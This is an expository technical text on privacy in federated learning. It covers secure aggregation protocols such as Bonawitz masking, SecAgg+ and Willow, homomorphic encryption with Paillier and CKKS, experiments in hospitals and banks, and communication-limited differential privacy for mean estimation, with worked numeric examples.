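Suppose every pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Each message then looks random to the server, but the masks cancel out when the server adds up all the messages.

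Exchanging full-length masks would take far too much bandwidth, so each pair of clients uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on a short seed, then expands it into a mask with a pseudorandom generator. Client u picks a secret number a and publishes g^a, where g is a public constant in a suitable group, and client v does the same with b. Both can then compute g^(ab), u as (g^b)^a and v as (g^a)^b. The server passes on the public keys but cannot work out the shared value from them. With one public key each, 10,000 clients can set up all 50 million pairwise seeds.

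If a client drops out after the others have added their masks, its half of each pair is missing and the sum is useless. To prevent this, each client splits its private key into shares beforehand and gives one to every other client. Any t shares can rebuild the key, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it. The server can collect t shares of the missing client's key and recompute its masks.

This repair could expose a client's update if its message is late rather than lost, because the server would already have the private key needed to remove its masks. Each client therefore adds a second mask, generated from a seed that it also splits into shares. For any given client, the others reveal shares of the private key if it dropped out or shares of the seed if it reported, but never both.

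### A sum of three clients

Let clients A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 8 and 3. They calculate modulo 100, so they keep only the last two digits, and −5 becomes 95. Any two of them can rebuild a secret, so t = 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private value | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Own mask | +30 | +71 | +54 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +62 | −62 | |
| Mask shared by A and C | +17 | | −17 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | +45 | −45 |
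| Message, modulo 100 | 14 | 62 | 95 |

If all three messages arrive, they add up to 171, or 71 modulo 100. The clients' own masks add up to 155, or 55. Subtracting 55 from 71 leaves 16, which is 5 + 8 + 3.

If C drops out before sending its message, the server has 14 + 62 = 76, which still contains the masks that A and B share with C. The server asks A and B for their shares of C's private key, rebuilds the key and recomputes those masks, 17 and 45. It also collects shares of A's and B's own masks and rebuilds them, getting 30 and 71. Subtracting all four masks gives 76 − 17 − 45 − 30 − 71 = −87, which is 13 modulo 100, the sum of 5 and 8.

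The shares are points on a curve, and the secret is the curve's value at zero. With t = 2, the curve is a straight line. To share the mask 30, A might choose the line 30 + 12z, calculated modulo the prime 101. A keeps the value at z = 1, 42, and gives B the value 54 and C the value 66. The server can recover 30 from 42 and 54. A single point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it can have any value at zero. For a larger t, the clients use polynomials of degree t − 1.

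If C's message, 95, arrives late, the server can remove the shared masks and get 95 + 17 + 45 = 157, which is 57 modulo 100. This is C's value, 3, plus C's own mask, 54, and A and B will not reveal their shares of that mask. Without C's own mask, the server would have learned C's value.

### The protocol step by step

1. Each client sends the server two public keys, one for agreeing on masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. The server distributes them.
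2. Each client picks the seed for its own mask. It splits this seed and its private mask key into shares, encrypts them for the other clients and sends them through the server.
3. Each client u sends its masked update, yᵤ = xᵤ + PRG(bᵤ) ± Σᵥ PRG(sᵤᵥ) (mod R). Here bᵤ is the seed of its own mask, sᵤᵥ is the seed it shares with client v, and PRG is the pseudorandom generator. The sign is plus for one member of each pair and minus for the other.
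4. The server announces which clients reported. Each of them signs this list and waits until it has seen t signatures on the same list.
5. The remaining clients send the shares that the server needs, and it computes the sum.

Step 4 is necessary only against a malicious server, which could tell some clients that u had dropped out and others that u had reported, and so collect both kinds of share. To do this, the server would need t signatures on each of two different lists. Honest clients sign only once, but colluding clients can sign twice, so if c of the n clients collude, the server can collect at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c signatures. The protocol therefore requires 2t > n + c.

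In the running example, t = 6,667 allows for 3,333 colluding clients and 3,333 dropouts, and the sum still contains at least 3,334 honest updates. If no clients collude, t = 5,001 is enough.

### What it costs each client

With keys and shares of 256 bits, a client in a cohort of n that trains a model with m parameters sends and receives

2n·256 + (5n − 4)·256 + m⌈log₂R⌉ bits.

The first term is for public keys, the second for shares and the third for the masked update. In the running example, keys and shares come to 17.9 million bits. If each coordinate of the update is a 16-bit integer, the masked update takes 30 million bits, for a total of 47.9 million bits, or 6 megabytes. An unprotected update takes 32 million bits at full precision and 16 million at 16 bits per coordinate.

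This total includes downloads. The client sends only 7.7 million of the 17.9 million bits for keys and shares, so its upload is 37.7 million bits, 18% more than the 32 million it would send without protection.

Total traffic is three times that of sending the same 16-bit integers unprotected, which exceeds the designers' target of a twofold increase. Bonawitz and colleagues met that target with about a thousand clients and a million parameters, where traffic grew by a factor of 1.73. With 16,384 clients the factor was 3.62, but it fell to 1.98 when the model had 16.8 million parameters. The traffic for keys and shares depends only on the number of clients, so it is a smaller share of the total for large models.

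Computation is a bigger problem. In the prototype, a client in a cohort of 1,000 took 1.4 seconds on a workstation to mask 100,000 numbers. The time grows in proportion to both the size of the cohort and the count of numbers, so the running example would take over two minutes there, and longer on a phone.

Dropouts barely affect the clients but add a lot of work for the server, which has to recreate the mask between every missing client and every surviving one. With 1,000 clients, the server needed 5 seconds if nobody dropped out and 181 seconds if 10% did. In the running example, the server would have to recreate 9 million masks after 1,000 dropouts. At the prototype's speed, this would take one processor core about 50 hours, though a server can divide the work among many cores.

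### Why masking undoes much of the compression

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* that masks hide a number perfectly only in arithmetic that wraps around. Clients therefore have to turn their updates into integers first. A client might limit each coordinate to a fixed range and round it to one of 65,536 levels, numbered 0 to 65,535.

The sum must not wrap around, or the server would recover a small total instead of the true, larger one. If each client sends integers from 0 to R_U − 1, the sum of n clients can reach n(R_U − 1), so R must be at least n(R_U − 1) + 1. Every coordinate therefore needs about log₂n extra bits, which is 13.3 for 10,000 clients. Each client has to send these extra bits even if its real value is small, because the masked value can be anything from 0 to R − 1.

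The extra bits weigh most on updates that clients have already compressed. The table shows millions of bits per client in the running example.

| Bits per coordinate before masking | Unprotected update | Masked update | Masked update, keys and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 30 | 47.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 22 | 39.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 17 | 34.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 31.9 |

With masking, even an update that contains only signs costs almost as many bits as an unprotected one at full precision.

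Ordinary sparsification is even less compatible with secure aggregation. If each client sends only its own largest coordinates, two clients that share a mask will usually send different coordinates, and the mask cancels only at those they both send. The positions of the coordinates sent can also reveal which words a user typed. A client could set its small coordinates to zero and mask the whole vector, but it would still have to send a million masked numbers.

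In *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Beguier, Andreux and Tramel (2020) found a way around this for groups of up to about ten hospitals. The clients first compute the union of the positions that each would send, then add up the signs at those positions. Each client splits its vector into random pieces that add up to the original and sends one piece to each of several servers, instead of masking in pairs. No individual values leak as long as one server does not collude with the others, but the clients learn the union of positions.

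The method depends on the group being small. If each client keeps 0.1% of its coordinates and the positions are random, the union covers about 1% of the model for ten clients. For 10,000 clients it covers 99.995%, so the method saves almost nothing. Real updates overlap more than random ones, which makes the union somewhat smaller.

### Fewer partners and fewer messages

Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues showed in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020) that clients don't need to share masks with everyone. In their protocol, usually called SecAgg+, each client exchanges keys and shares with a number of neighbours that grows only logarithmically with the size of the cohort.

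The network has to stay connected. If dropouts or colluding clients cut off a small group, the masks inside that group cancel on their own and the server learns the group's sum. Bonawitz and colleagues had already considered using fewer pairs, but warned that a malicious server that knows the pairs could choose whom to report as missing.

With 10,000 clients, of which up to 5% are corrupt and 5% drop out, Bell and colleagues' protocol requires each client to communicate with only 3% of the others. This guarantees that its update is summed with at least 5,000 others. If the 2017 formula holds with 300 neighbours in place of 10,000 clients, keys and shares in the running example shrink from 17.9 million bits to about 0.5 million. The total is then 30.5 million bits, slightly less than an unprotected update at full precision. Masking takes about 4 seconds instead of over two minutes. The masked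 update still needs 30 bits per coordinate, since R depends on how many updates go into the sum.

SecAgg+ still requires clients to wait for each other. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), in *Willow*, point out that if suitable phones check in at ten per second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the first may be gone before the last arrive. In Willow, each client sends one message whenever it is ready and can then go offline. The work of unmasking moves to a committee of, say, 100 other devices:

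1. The committee creates a public key. Its members hold the matching private key in pieces.
2. Each client encrypts its update under a fresh key of its own, then encrypts that key with the committee's public key. It sends both to the server, with a proof that it knows the key it encrypted.
3. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The scheme is such that the sum of the encrypted updates is an encryption of the summed updates under the sum of the keys.
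4. The committee decrypts the sum of the keys, and the server uses it to decrypt the sum of the updates.

The committee handles only short keys, so its work doesn't grow with the size of the model. If a client never sends its message, the sum leaves that client out and no repair is needed. The proof in step 2 stops a dishonest client from constructing its encrypted key from other clients' encrypted keys so that the total reveals a single client's key.

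For 16-bit values and ten million parameters, the encrypted update takes 27 bits per parameter with 1,000 clients and 34 with 100,000. The upload in the running example would therefore be around 4 megabytes, about the same as with no protection. The server takes 0.4 seconds to check each client's proofs, or 68 minutes for 10,000 clients. This is over a hundred times as long as the server's work in comparable protocols, but the server can check proofs in parallel as messages arrive. At 2024 cloud prices, computing a sum over a million clients would have cost less than 50 cents.

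In exchange, clients have to trust that most of the committee will not collude with the server. If a majority does collude, it and the server can together decrypt any client's key. An honest client's message stays protected even if all the other clients are corrupt, although the server could then subtract their updates from the sum to recover the honest client's update.

To protect against a malicious server, Willow also needs verifiers, who check that the server has counted no client twice. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the committee's work. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) is another design in which clients interact only once. *DisAgg* (2026) criticises OPA for its heavy computation and has a small committee of clients compute the sum instead.

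### How low the cost can go

In large networks, clients may send their updates through relays, such as local servers, which add them up and pass on the result. *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how little communication such a system needs. The paper requires perfect secrecy, which holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. No relay may learn anything about the updates, and the server may learn only their sum, even if up to T clients share everything they know with the server or with one relay.

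Let U₀ be the smallest number of relays that survive and V₀ the smallest number of surviving clients per relay. Secure aggregation is possible only if U₀V₀ > T. In the first round, every client must send a message at least as long as its update, and so must every relay. In the second round, which recovers the sum of the masks, the amount each relay must send to the server, as a fraction of the update's length, is at least

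1/(U₀ − ⌊T/V₀⌋),

and a fraction of 1/(U₀ − T/V₀) is always enough. The two are equal when V₀ divides T.

Suppose the 10,000 clients of the running example sit behind 100 relays, with 100 clients each. Suppose also that at least 80 relays survive, with at least 80 clients each, and that up to 1,600 clients collude. Each relay has to send one full-length message and a second one 1/60 as long. The server receives at most 100 full-length vectors instead of 10,000.

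The result implies that no masking scheme can make the main message shorter than the data it hides. SecAgg+ and Willow are close to this limit. The theorem assumes that updates are incompressible and that the sum may wrap around, so it does not count the extra bits needed to prevent overflow.

It also leaves out the communication needed to deliver secret keys, which a trusted third party must distribute in advance. In one of the paper's examples, with nine clients, each client needs an 11-symbol key to protect a two-symbol update. *On hierarchical secure aggregation against relay and user collusion* (2025) shows that if each client splits its update among n relays and h of them may collude, its key must be at least h/n as long as the update, up to the full length. The 2017 protocol avoids long keys by expanding short seeds, which is secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

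### What the sum still gives away

With secure aggregation, the server can still see that somebody in the cohort typed a certain word, but not who. How much this protects a person depends on how well the other updates hide theirs. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured this with mutual information, the average number of bits that the sum reveals about one client's contribution. For N clients that each take one gradient step on a batch of B examples, they proved that one round leaks at most

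C·d*/((N − 1)B) + (d*/2)·log(N/(N − 1)).

Here C is a constant that depends on the distribution of the gradients, and d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. In experiments with small photographs, the estimated leakage fell below 5% of the information in a batch once 20 clients took part, but it increased with the number of rounds.

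The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the gradients behave roughly like Gaussian noise. Neither assumption holds for users whose typing is unusual, and a privacy failure would harm them most. The bound is also an average, while differential privacy protects every person in every case.

Even a small average leakage can include something sensitive. In the running example, if d* is close to the full million, the second term alone allows 72 bits per client per round. That is far too little for a photograph but enough for a 16-digit card number, which takes 53 bits. The bound does not rule out such a leak, but it does not show that one occurs.

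For membership inference, the server only has to learn one bit, which is whether a certain person's update is part of the sum. Suppose it knows exactly what update u that person would send. It can multiply the sum by u, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products. If all updates have length 1, the person's own update contributes exactly 1. If the other 9,999 updates point in random directions in a million dimensions, each contributes about 0.001, positive or negative, and together they typically contribute about 0.1, so the person's presence shifts the result by about ten standard deviations.

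Real updates are harder to test because they resemble each other and so effectively vary in far fewer dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, the signal would be no larger than the background. The server would also rarely know u exactly. But a cohort of 10,000 clearly doesn't guarantee protection against membership inference when the model has many more parameters than the cohort has clients. Differential privacy would help. The amount of noise central differential privacy needs for ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 3.73 per coordinate, and it adds a random error of the same size to the test result, which hides a signal of 1.

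### When the server is malicious

The security proofs guarantee that the server sees an honest client's update only as part of a sum with many others. A malicious server can weaken this guarantee by influencing which other clients take part. If it controls most of the cohort through fake clients, it can subtract their known updates from the sum.

The full 2017 protocol relies on an independent registry of public keys, which lets clients check that a key belongs to a registered participant. The registry must also make it hard to register fake devices in large numbers. Without a registry, the server could pose as all of a client's partners during the key exchange. Bonawitz and colleagues argued in 2016 that this risk was tolerable, because it is almost unavoidable when phones cannot identify each other and because outsiders could audit the small piece of code that handles the keys. Willow does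 not use a registry of clients, but Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server can still add fake clients, and they suggest differential privacy as a mitigation.

Secure aggregation also does not stop the server from altering the model so that one client's data stands out in the sum. The bound by Elkordy and colleagues does not apply then, because it assumes that the server follows the training procedure.

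The secrecy also protects dishonest clients. A client can double its update to gain more influence over the model, and the server cannot inspect individual updates to detect this. Bonawitz and colleagues considered making clients prove that their values lie in the allowed range, but with the methods they knew in 2017, a single such proof would have taken more resources than the entire protocol.

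## Encrypted updates among hospitals and banks

Training among institutions is easier to organise than training among phones. Liu and colleagues put the usual number of participants at 2 to 100, and most of them stay online from one round to the next. Institutions can use heavier cryptography, but they also tend to want stronger secrecy. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains that organisations usually want to keep the trained model to themselves, so even the server, which may run in a public cloud, should not see it. Secure aggregation doesn't achieve this, because it shows the server the sum of the updates. With additively homomorphic encryption, the server can add up the updates without being able to read them or their total.

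### Who holds the key

Zhang and colleagues worked with FATE, a federated learning framework developed by the Chinese bank WeBank. A round with encryption goes like this:

1. Before training, one randomly chosen client generates a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. It sends both to the other clients, but the server never gets the private key.
2. Each client computes its update and encrypts it with the public key.
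3. The server combines the ciphertexts into an encryption of the sum and sends this to every client.
4. Each client decrypts the sum and updates its own copy of the model.

If a hospital drops out, the server can still add up the updates that arrive, because there are no masks to repair. However, all clients share the same private key, and if one of them passes it to the server, the server can decrypt every update it has received. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao et al., 2023) uses a separate key authority to distribute the keys, but the problem remains because every client still holds the private key. A threshold scheme fixes this by giving each client only a piece of the key, so that several must cooperate to decrypt anything.

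The usual security argument also assumes a semi-honest server. A malicious one could send out one hospital's ciphertext in place of the sum, and the other hospitals would decrypt it.

### Adding numbers without decrypting them

The Paillier scheme, from 1999, is a common choice. The public key is n = p·q, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a whole number m smaller than n, a client picks a random number r and computes

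c = (1 + mn)·rⁿ mod n².

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers they encrypt, because (1 + m₁n)(1 + m₂n) equals 1 + (m₁ + m₂)n plus a multiple of n², which is zero modulo n².

Suppose p = 5 and q = 7, so that n = 35 and n² = 1,225. Hospital A encrypts 5 with r = 2 and gets 718. Hospital B encrypts 8 with r = 3 and gets 292. The server multiplies 718 by 292 modulo 1,225 and gets 181. To decrypt, a hospital raises 181 to the power 12, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, and gets 561 modulo 1,225. It then computes (561 − 1)/35 = 16 and multiplies by 3, the inverse of 12 modulo 35. The result is 48, or 13 modulo 35, which is 5 + 8.

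### Why ciphertexts are so large

The random number r is necessary because anyone can encrypt with the public key. Without r, the server could encrypt its own guesses and compare them with what a hospital sent. Each value therefore needs a huge number of possible ciphertexts. The number n must also be too large for anyone to factor, which in 2019 meant at least 2,048 bits.

A Paillier ciphertext can be any number up to n² − 1, as *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022) notes, so it takes 4,096 bits however small the hidden value is. That is 128 times the size of a 32-bit coordinate. Zhang and colleagues measured an increase of over 150 times in practice, partly because the software also stores extra information about decimal values. In their largest test, nine clients on three continents trained a text model. Encryption increased the traffic per iteration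 from 276 megabytes to 44.1 gigabytes and made each iteration take about 150 times as long. Clients spent around 80% of their time encrypting and decrypting and less than 0.5% computing gradients. WeBank told the researchers that the overhead of encryption was too high for most of its applications.

CKKS, a newer scheme, works with approximate real numbers and encrypts thousands of them at once. With the settings in *FedML-HE*, a ciphertext holds 4,096 values and takes 266 kilobytes, or 66.5 bytes per value. An unencrypted value takes 4 bytes, so encryption makes the data 16.6 times larger. ResNet-18, a standard image network, grew from 48 to 797 megabytes. Very small models expand more, because even a few values need a full ciphertext. A linear model with 101 parameters grew by a factor of 241.

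Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, point out that a quantum computer could break Paillier, while the mathematical problem behind CKKS is thought to be hard even for a quantum computer to solve. This is another advantage of CKKS for medical data, which stays sensitive for decades.

### Packing many values into one ciphertext

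Paillier can encrypt a number of up to 2,048 bits, so encrypting one 32-bit value at a time wastes most of that space. Zhang and colleagues round the gradients to a few bits each and write many of them side by side as one long number. In decimal digits, hospital A might pack 12 and 34 as 012034, and hospital B might pack 95 and 7 as 095007. The sum is 107041, which unpacks to 107 and 41. The spare zeros leave room for a large total, so it doesn't carry into the number beside it. *FedBit* (2025) gives a binary example with two spare bits for each 8-bit weight, enough for up to four clients.

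Zhang and colleagues tested packing on three models. It reduced traffic by a factor of 66 to 101, to roughly twice the unencrypted amount. Training ran 23 to 93 times faster than with unpacked encryption, and rounding reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

However, packing does not combine well with sparsification. *FLASHE* (2021) explains that the server cannot distinguish the values inside a packed ciphertext. If each hospital sent only its own largest coordinates, the server could not match them up across hospitals.

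### Encrypting only the most revealing parameters

In *FedML-HE*, clients encrypt only part of the update. Before training, each client calculates how strongly each parameter's gradient responds to a change in the correct answers. The server averages these scores in encrypted form, and the clients agree on a list of the most sensitive parameters. They all encrypt the same positions, so packing still works. *SenseCrypt* (2025), a selective method that cannot use packing, uses Paillier, in which a single encrypted parameter takes 768 bytes, compared with 333,324 in CKKS.

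Encrypting 30% of a large image model's parameters lowered the expansion factor from 16.6 to 5.7, and encrypting 10% lowered it to 2.6. The table shows the methods applied to the running example's million-coordinate update, but with ten hospitals instead of 10,000 phones.

| Encryption | Upload per hospital |
|---|---|
| None, 32 bits per coordinate | 4 MB |
| Paillier, one value per ciphertext | 512 MB |
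| Paillier, 170 values of 8 bits per ciphertext | 3 MB |
| CKKS, all parameters | 67 MB |
| CKKS, 30% of parameters | 23 MB |
| CKKS, 10% of parameters | 10 MB |

Packed Paillier beats even the unencrypted update here because the hospitals first round to 8 bits. An unencrypted 8-bit update would take 1 megabyte.

The server can read whatever clients leave unencrypted. Jin and colleagues found that encrypting the most sensitive 10% of the parameters stopped an attack on a small image network, while 42.5% had to be encrypted when parameters were chosen at random. For a language model, encrypting the most sensitive 30% gave better protection than encrypting a random 75%. They recommend encrypting the most sensitive 30% plus the first and last layers.

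The image test is weak evidence because it used the 2019 attack that pruning also defeats. The later attack by Yue and colleagues succeeded even when pruning left only 5% of the entries. The cases differ, since pruning keeps the largest entries and selective encryption hides the most sensitive ones, but a server that sees 70% or 90% of an update still has a lot of information to use in an attack.

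Jin and colleagues also prove that encrypting the most sensitive fraction p of the parameters multiplies the privacy budget ε by (1 − p)², if clients add noise to the unencrypted parameters and the parameters' sensitivities are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Encrypting 30% of the parameters therefore only about halves ε, and there is no guarantee without the noise. Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues describe the earlier evidence for selective encryption as almost entirely empirical. They derive a lower bound on the attacker's reconstruction error that depends on the share of encrypted parameters and the complexity of the model.

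### The heart-recording experiment

*Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that encryption had added up to 1,200% to the cost of training a diagnostic model. The experiment comes from a doctoral project at Istanbul Technical University, which Yüksel (2026) summarises in *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring*. The journal article *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* appeared in May 2026.

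Yüksel divided PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 heart recordings from 18,869 patients, among simulated hospitals in four different ways. The hospitals encrypted their updates with CKKS to protect them from a semi-honest server. The model reached 98.46% accuracy when trained on all the data in one place.

| How the data are divided | Accuracy | Added by encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital has different patients | 97.82% | 30% |
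| Each hospital has different measurements of the same patients | 99.91% | 456% |
| Different patients, plus one site with heart-recording features for everyone | 98.18% | 58% |
| A mixed division in which one site also acts as the server and holds the diagnoses | 97.09% | 1,200% |

The overhead measures computation, not traffic, so 1,200% means thirteen times as much computing. It depends so heavily on how the data are divided probably because hospitals with different patients can train on their own and encrypt only the finished update. Hospitals that hold different measurements of the same patients have to exchange intermediate results during training, which the system also encrypts.

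The accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of encryption, because Yüksel compares encrypted federated training with centralised training rather than with the same federated training without encryption. Encryption cannot make a model better, so the 99.91% must be at least partly due to how the data and the model were split. The experiment also added no differential privacy noise, so the figures do not show how noise affects accuracy.

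### The same comparison with noise

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) compares plain, encrypted and noised training. The models used Swedish health registers covering about 660,000 people to predict who would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. The data were split by county among four sites connected over the public internet, two on the researchers' own platform and two at outside companies. The system was not in clinical use. Both models were tiny, with 66 parameters in the neural network and 11 in the logistic regression.

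The table gives the AUC and the share of future patients that the model identified. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random future patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Neural network: AUC | Patients found | Regression: AUC | Patients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.672 | 16.6% | 0.670 | 20.5% |
| Federated | 0.680 | 18.4% | 0.663 | 20.4% |
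| Federated, encrypted | 0.686 | 19.0% | 0.664 | 20.5% |
| Federated, with noise | 0.657 | 7.9% | 0.623 | 1.8% |

Encryption made no real difference. Adding noise lowered the AUC by only two to four points, but the neural network then identified fewer than half as many patients as before, and the regression identified almost none.

The privacy guarantee was weak. The neural network used ε = 1, but this covered only the choice of which coordinates to send in a single round. The noise on their values had a separate setting, and there were 250 rounds. For the regression, ε was 10,000, which is too large to limit privacy loss meaningfully. Each site also added its noise locally, which is the least efficient method.

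The neural network took 10.5 hours to train without protection, 17.7 hours with encryption and 17.4 hours with noise. Encrypting and decrypting took each site only 0.02 seconds per round, or 5 seconds over the whole run, so most of the extra seven hours with encryption must have another cause, such as slow machines or network delays.

The encrypted update of the neural network took up 5.4 megabytes, about 20,000 times the 264 bytes its 66 numbers would take up unencrypted. With four sites and good connections, the extra size hardly matters. Sharma and colleagues concluded that encryption was the more practical choice for their application.

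### Why the decrypted model can still leak

Encryption barely affects accuracy because the clients decrypt the same sum they would have computed without it. With Paillier, the sum is exact once the values are converted to whole numbers. CKKS introduces small errors, but Jin and colleagues measured no change in test accuracy with at least 33 bits of precision. With 14 bits, accuracy fell by up to 1.85 percentage points.

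Encryption does not remove sensitive information from the combined result. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum and read the other's exactly. With four, each can work out the total of the other three, which was all that the text attack by Shrikanth and colleagues needed. Membership inference on the finished model also works as well as it would without encryption.

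Differential privacy addresses this problem, and it can reduce accuracy much less than it did in the Swedish experiment. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, simulated five banks, each with 200,000 synthetic payments, about 0.5% of them fraudulent. No bank saw every type of fraud. Each bank clipped the gradient of every payment during training and added noise at each step, a method known as DP-SGD. They used neither homomorphic encryption nor secure aggregation.

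Roth and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of frauds detected. After 20 rounds without noise, banks training alone averaged 0.643, federated training reached 0.903 and centralised training 0.925. The next table shows federated training after 100 rounds, where ε covers the entire run.

| Privacy budget | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0.920 |
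| ε = 50 | 0.889 |
| ε = 10 | 0.879 |
| ε = 1 | 0.791 |

Even at ε = 1, the shared model did better than banks training alone without noise. The noise can be fairly weak because the guarantee covers only single payments. A customer with 20 payments in the data has an ε of up to 20 instead of 1, and the bank's overall business patterns have no meaningful protection. Roth and colleagues warn that a drop of 0.04 matters at high transaction volumes, and that real fraudsters adapt in ways the synthetic ones in their study do not.

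Researchers disagree about which protection institutions should start with. In *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026) reviewed the literature in July but ran no experiments. They rate the effect of homomorphic encryption on accuracy as low but its operational complexity as very high. For hospitals they recommend encrypted connections and secure aggregation, with differential privacy where a formal guarantee is required. Zhang and colleagues had rejected secure aggregation for this setting because it shows the server the combined update. The choice between homomorphic encryption and secure aggregation depends largely on whether the hospitals mind the server's operator seeing the model.

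## How few bits a private average needs

Masks and encryption make updates larger. Differential privacy should allow smaller ones, because a server that will add noise to the average gains little from exact updates. To find out how far clients can shrink their messages, researchers reduce a training round to one task, distributed mean estimation. Each of n clients holds a vector with d coordinates and a length of at most 1, such as a clipped update, and may send b bits to the server, which estimates the average of the vectors. Researchers judge a method by its squared error on the worst-case set of vectors.

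Most of the results concern unbiased methods, whose errors average to zero over many repetitions. The standard proofs that training converges require unbiasedness, but an unbiased estimate can be much less accurate in a single round than a biased one.

### One bit per client under local privacy

For local differential privacy, Chen, Kairouz and Özgür (2020), in *Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Trilemma*, gave a method whose squared error is of order

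d / (n · min(ε², ε, b)).

"Of order" means that the formula omits a constant factor. They also proved that no method can improve on this order if n · min(ε², ε, b) is larger than d.

Only the smallest of the three terms matters. If ε is at most 1, the smallest is always ε², so sending one bit per client gives the same error as sending a million. At ε = 5, one bit gives an error of d/n and five bits give d/(5n), but a sixth bit doesn't reduce the error further.

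Privacy and message length both limit how much the server can learn about the update. Because of the factor e^ε in the definition of differential privacy, a message of any length carries at most 1.44ε bits of information about the update, and for small ε the limit shrinks further, in proportion to ε². Any bits beyond the limit carry only noise, which the client can leave out. If b, the message length in bits, is well below ε, the short message already restricts most of what the server could learn, so the client needs to add very little noise. The tighter constraint therefore determines the error, and meeting the other adds no further error.

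The method is called SQKR, for subsampled and quantised Kashin's response. It works like this:

1. The client rewrites its update as a list of N coefficients, where N is somewhat larger than d, so that no coefficient is much larger than 1/√N. This is Kashin's representation.
2. It rounds each coefficient at random to the upper or lower limit of the allowed range, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. If the limits are ±0.001, a coefficient of 0.0005 becomes +0.001 with probability 75% and −0.001 otherwise. Each coefficient now takes one bit.
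3. It picks k of these bits at random, where k is roughly the smaller of ε and b. The client and the server draw the positions from shared random numbers, so the client doesn't have to send them.
4. It applies randomised response. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 2^k − 1) it sends the k bits as they are, and otherwise it sends one of the other 2^k − 1 possible strings.
5. The server scales up what it receives to make up for the unsent coefficients and the false answers, converts the coefficients back and averages over all clients.

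The first step protects against a random sample of coordinates that misses most of the update. If an update had all its length in one coordinate, a client that picked coordinates at random would nearly always send only zeros. Kashin's representation spreads the information so evenly that every coefficient is equally useful. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues produced it with random sign flips and a Hadamard matrix, a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones.

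In the running example, this construction turns the million coordinates into about two million coefficients. Each phone sends the sign of one coefficient, correctly with probability 73%. Without shared randomness, it would also have to send the coefficient's position, which takes about 20 more bits. Chen and colleagues proved that this extra communication is nearly unavoidable, because any method without shared randomness whose error vanishes as the number of clients grows needs at least log₂d − 2 bits, or 18 here.

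### Why the order of the steps matters

A seemingly simpler approach is to apply the best privacy method and the best compression method one after the other. PrivUnit, the most accurate local method when bits are unlimited, replaces an update with a random vector that, on average, points only slightly towards it. These vectors therefore have to be very long to average out to the true update. Their length is about √(d/min(ε, ε²)), which is 1,000 in the running example.

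Suppose a client now compresses this vector by sending b random coordinates, which the server scales up by d/b. The error from this step is about d/b times the squared length of the vector. For the original update, the squared length is at most 1. For the output of PrivUnit it is about d, so the total error becomes

d² / (n · b · min(ε, ε²)).

With one bit per client, this method gives an error of 100 million in the running example, compared with 100 for SQKR. SQKR compresses while the vector is still short, then randomises only the few remaining bits.

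Chen and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 100,000 simulated vectors with ε = b = 1. The error of SQKR grew in proportion to the number of coordinates, while that of the two-step method grew faster. With 200 coordinates and ε = 5, SQKR was about as accurate as PrivUnit while sending 40 bits instead of about 6,400.

### An error of 100 is worse than no answer

For the running example, the formula gives an error of 1,000,000/10,000 = 100. This is lower than the 1,390 from plain Gaussian noise under local privacy, but still useless in a single round, because always answering zero would give an error of at most 1.

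The optimality proof does not cover this case, because n · min(ε², ε, b) is 10,000 and d is a million. Other methods might therefore achieve an error below SQKR's 100. For instance, the server could shrink its estimate towards zero, which would lower the error to 0.99 at best. Guessing zero without any messages would already give an error of 1, so the server learns almost nothing from the 10,000 messages. By the formula, a million clients would bring SQKR's error down to 1, and seven million would match the 0.14 of central differential privacy.

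The missing constant comes from correcting for the false answers in step 4. At ε = 1, it multiplies the error by 4.7, so the real figure is nearer 500 than 100. *Exact Optimality of Communication-Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Distributed Mean Estimation* (Isik, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses this constant. The client and the server use shared randomness to draw 2^b vectors that lie as far apart as possible. The client then sends the index of one vector, and is e^ε times as likely to choose each of the vectors closest to its own update as each of the others. With b = ε bits, the error comes very close to PrivUnit's. *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) compresses PrivUnit's output to an average of about ε bits plus a small overhead.

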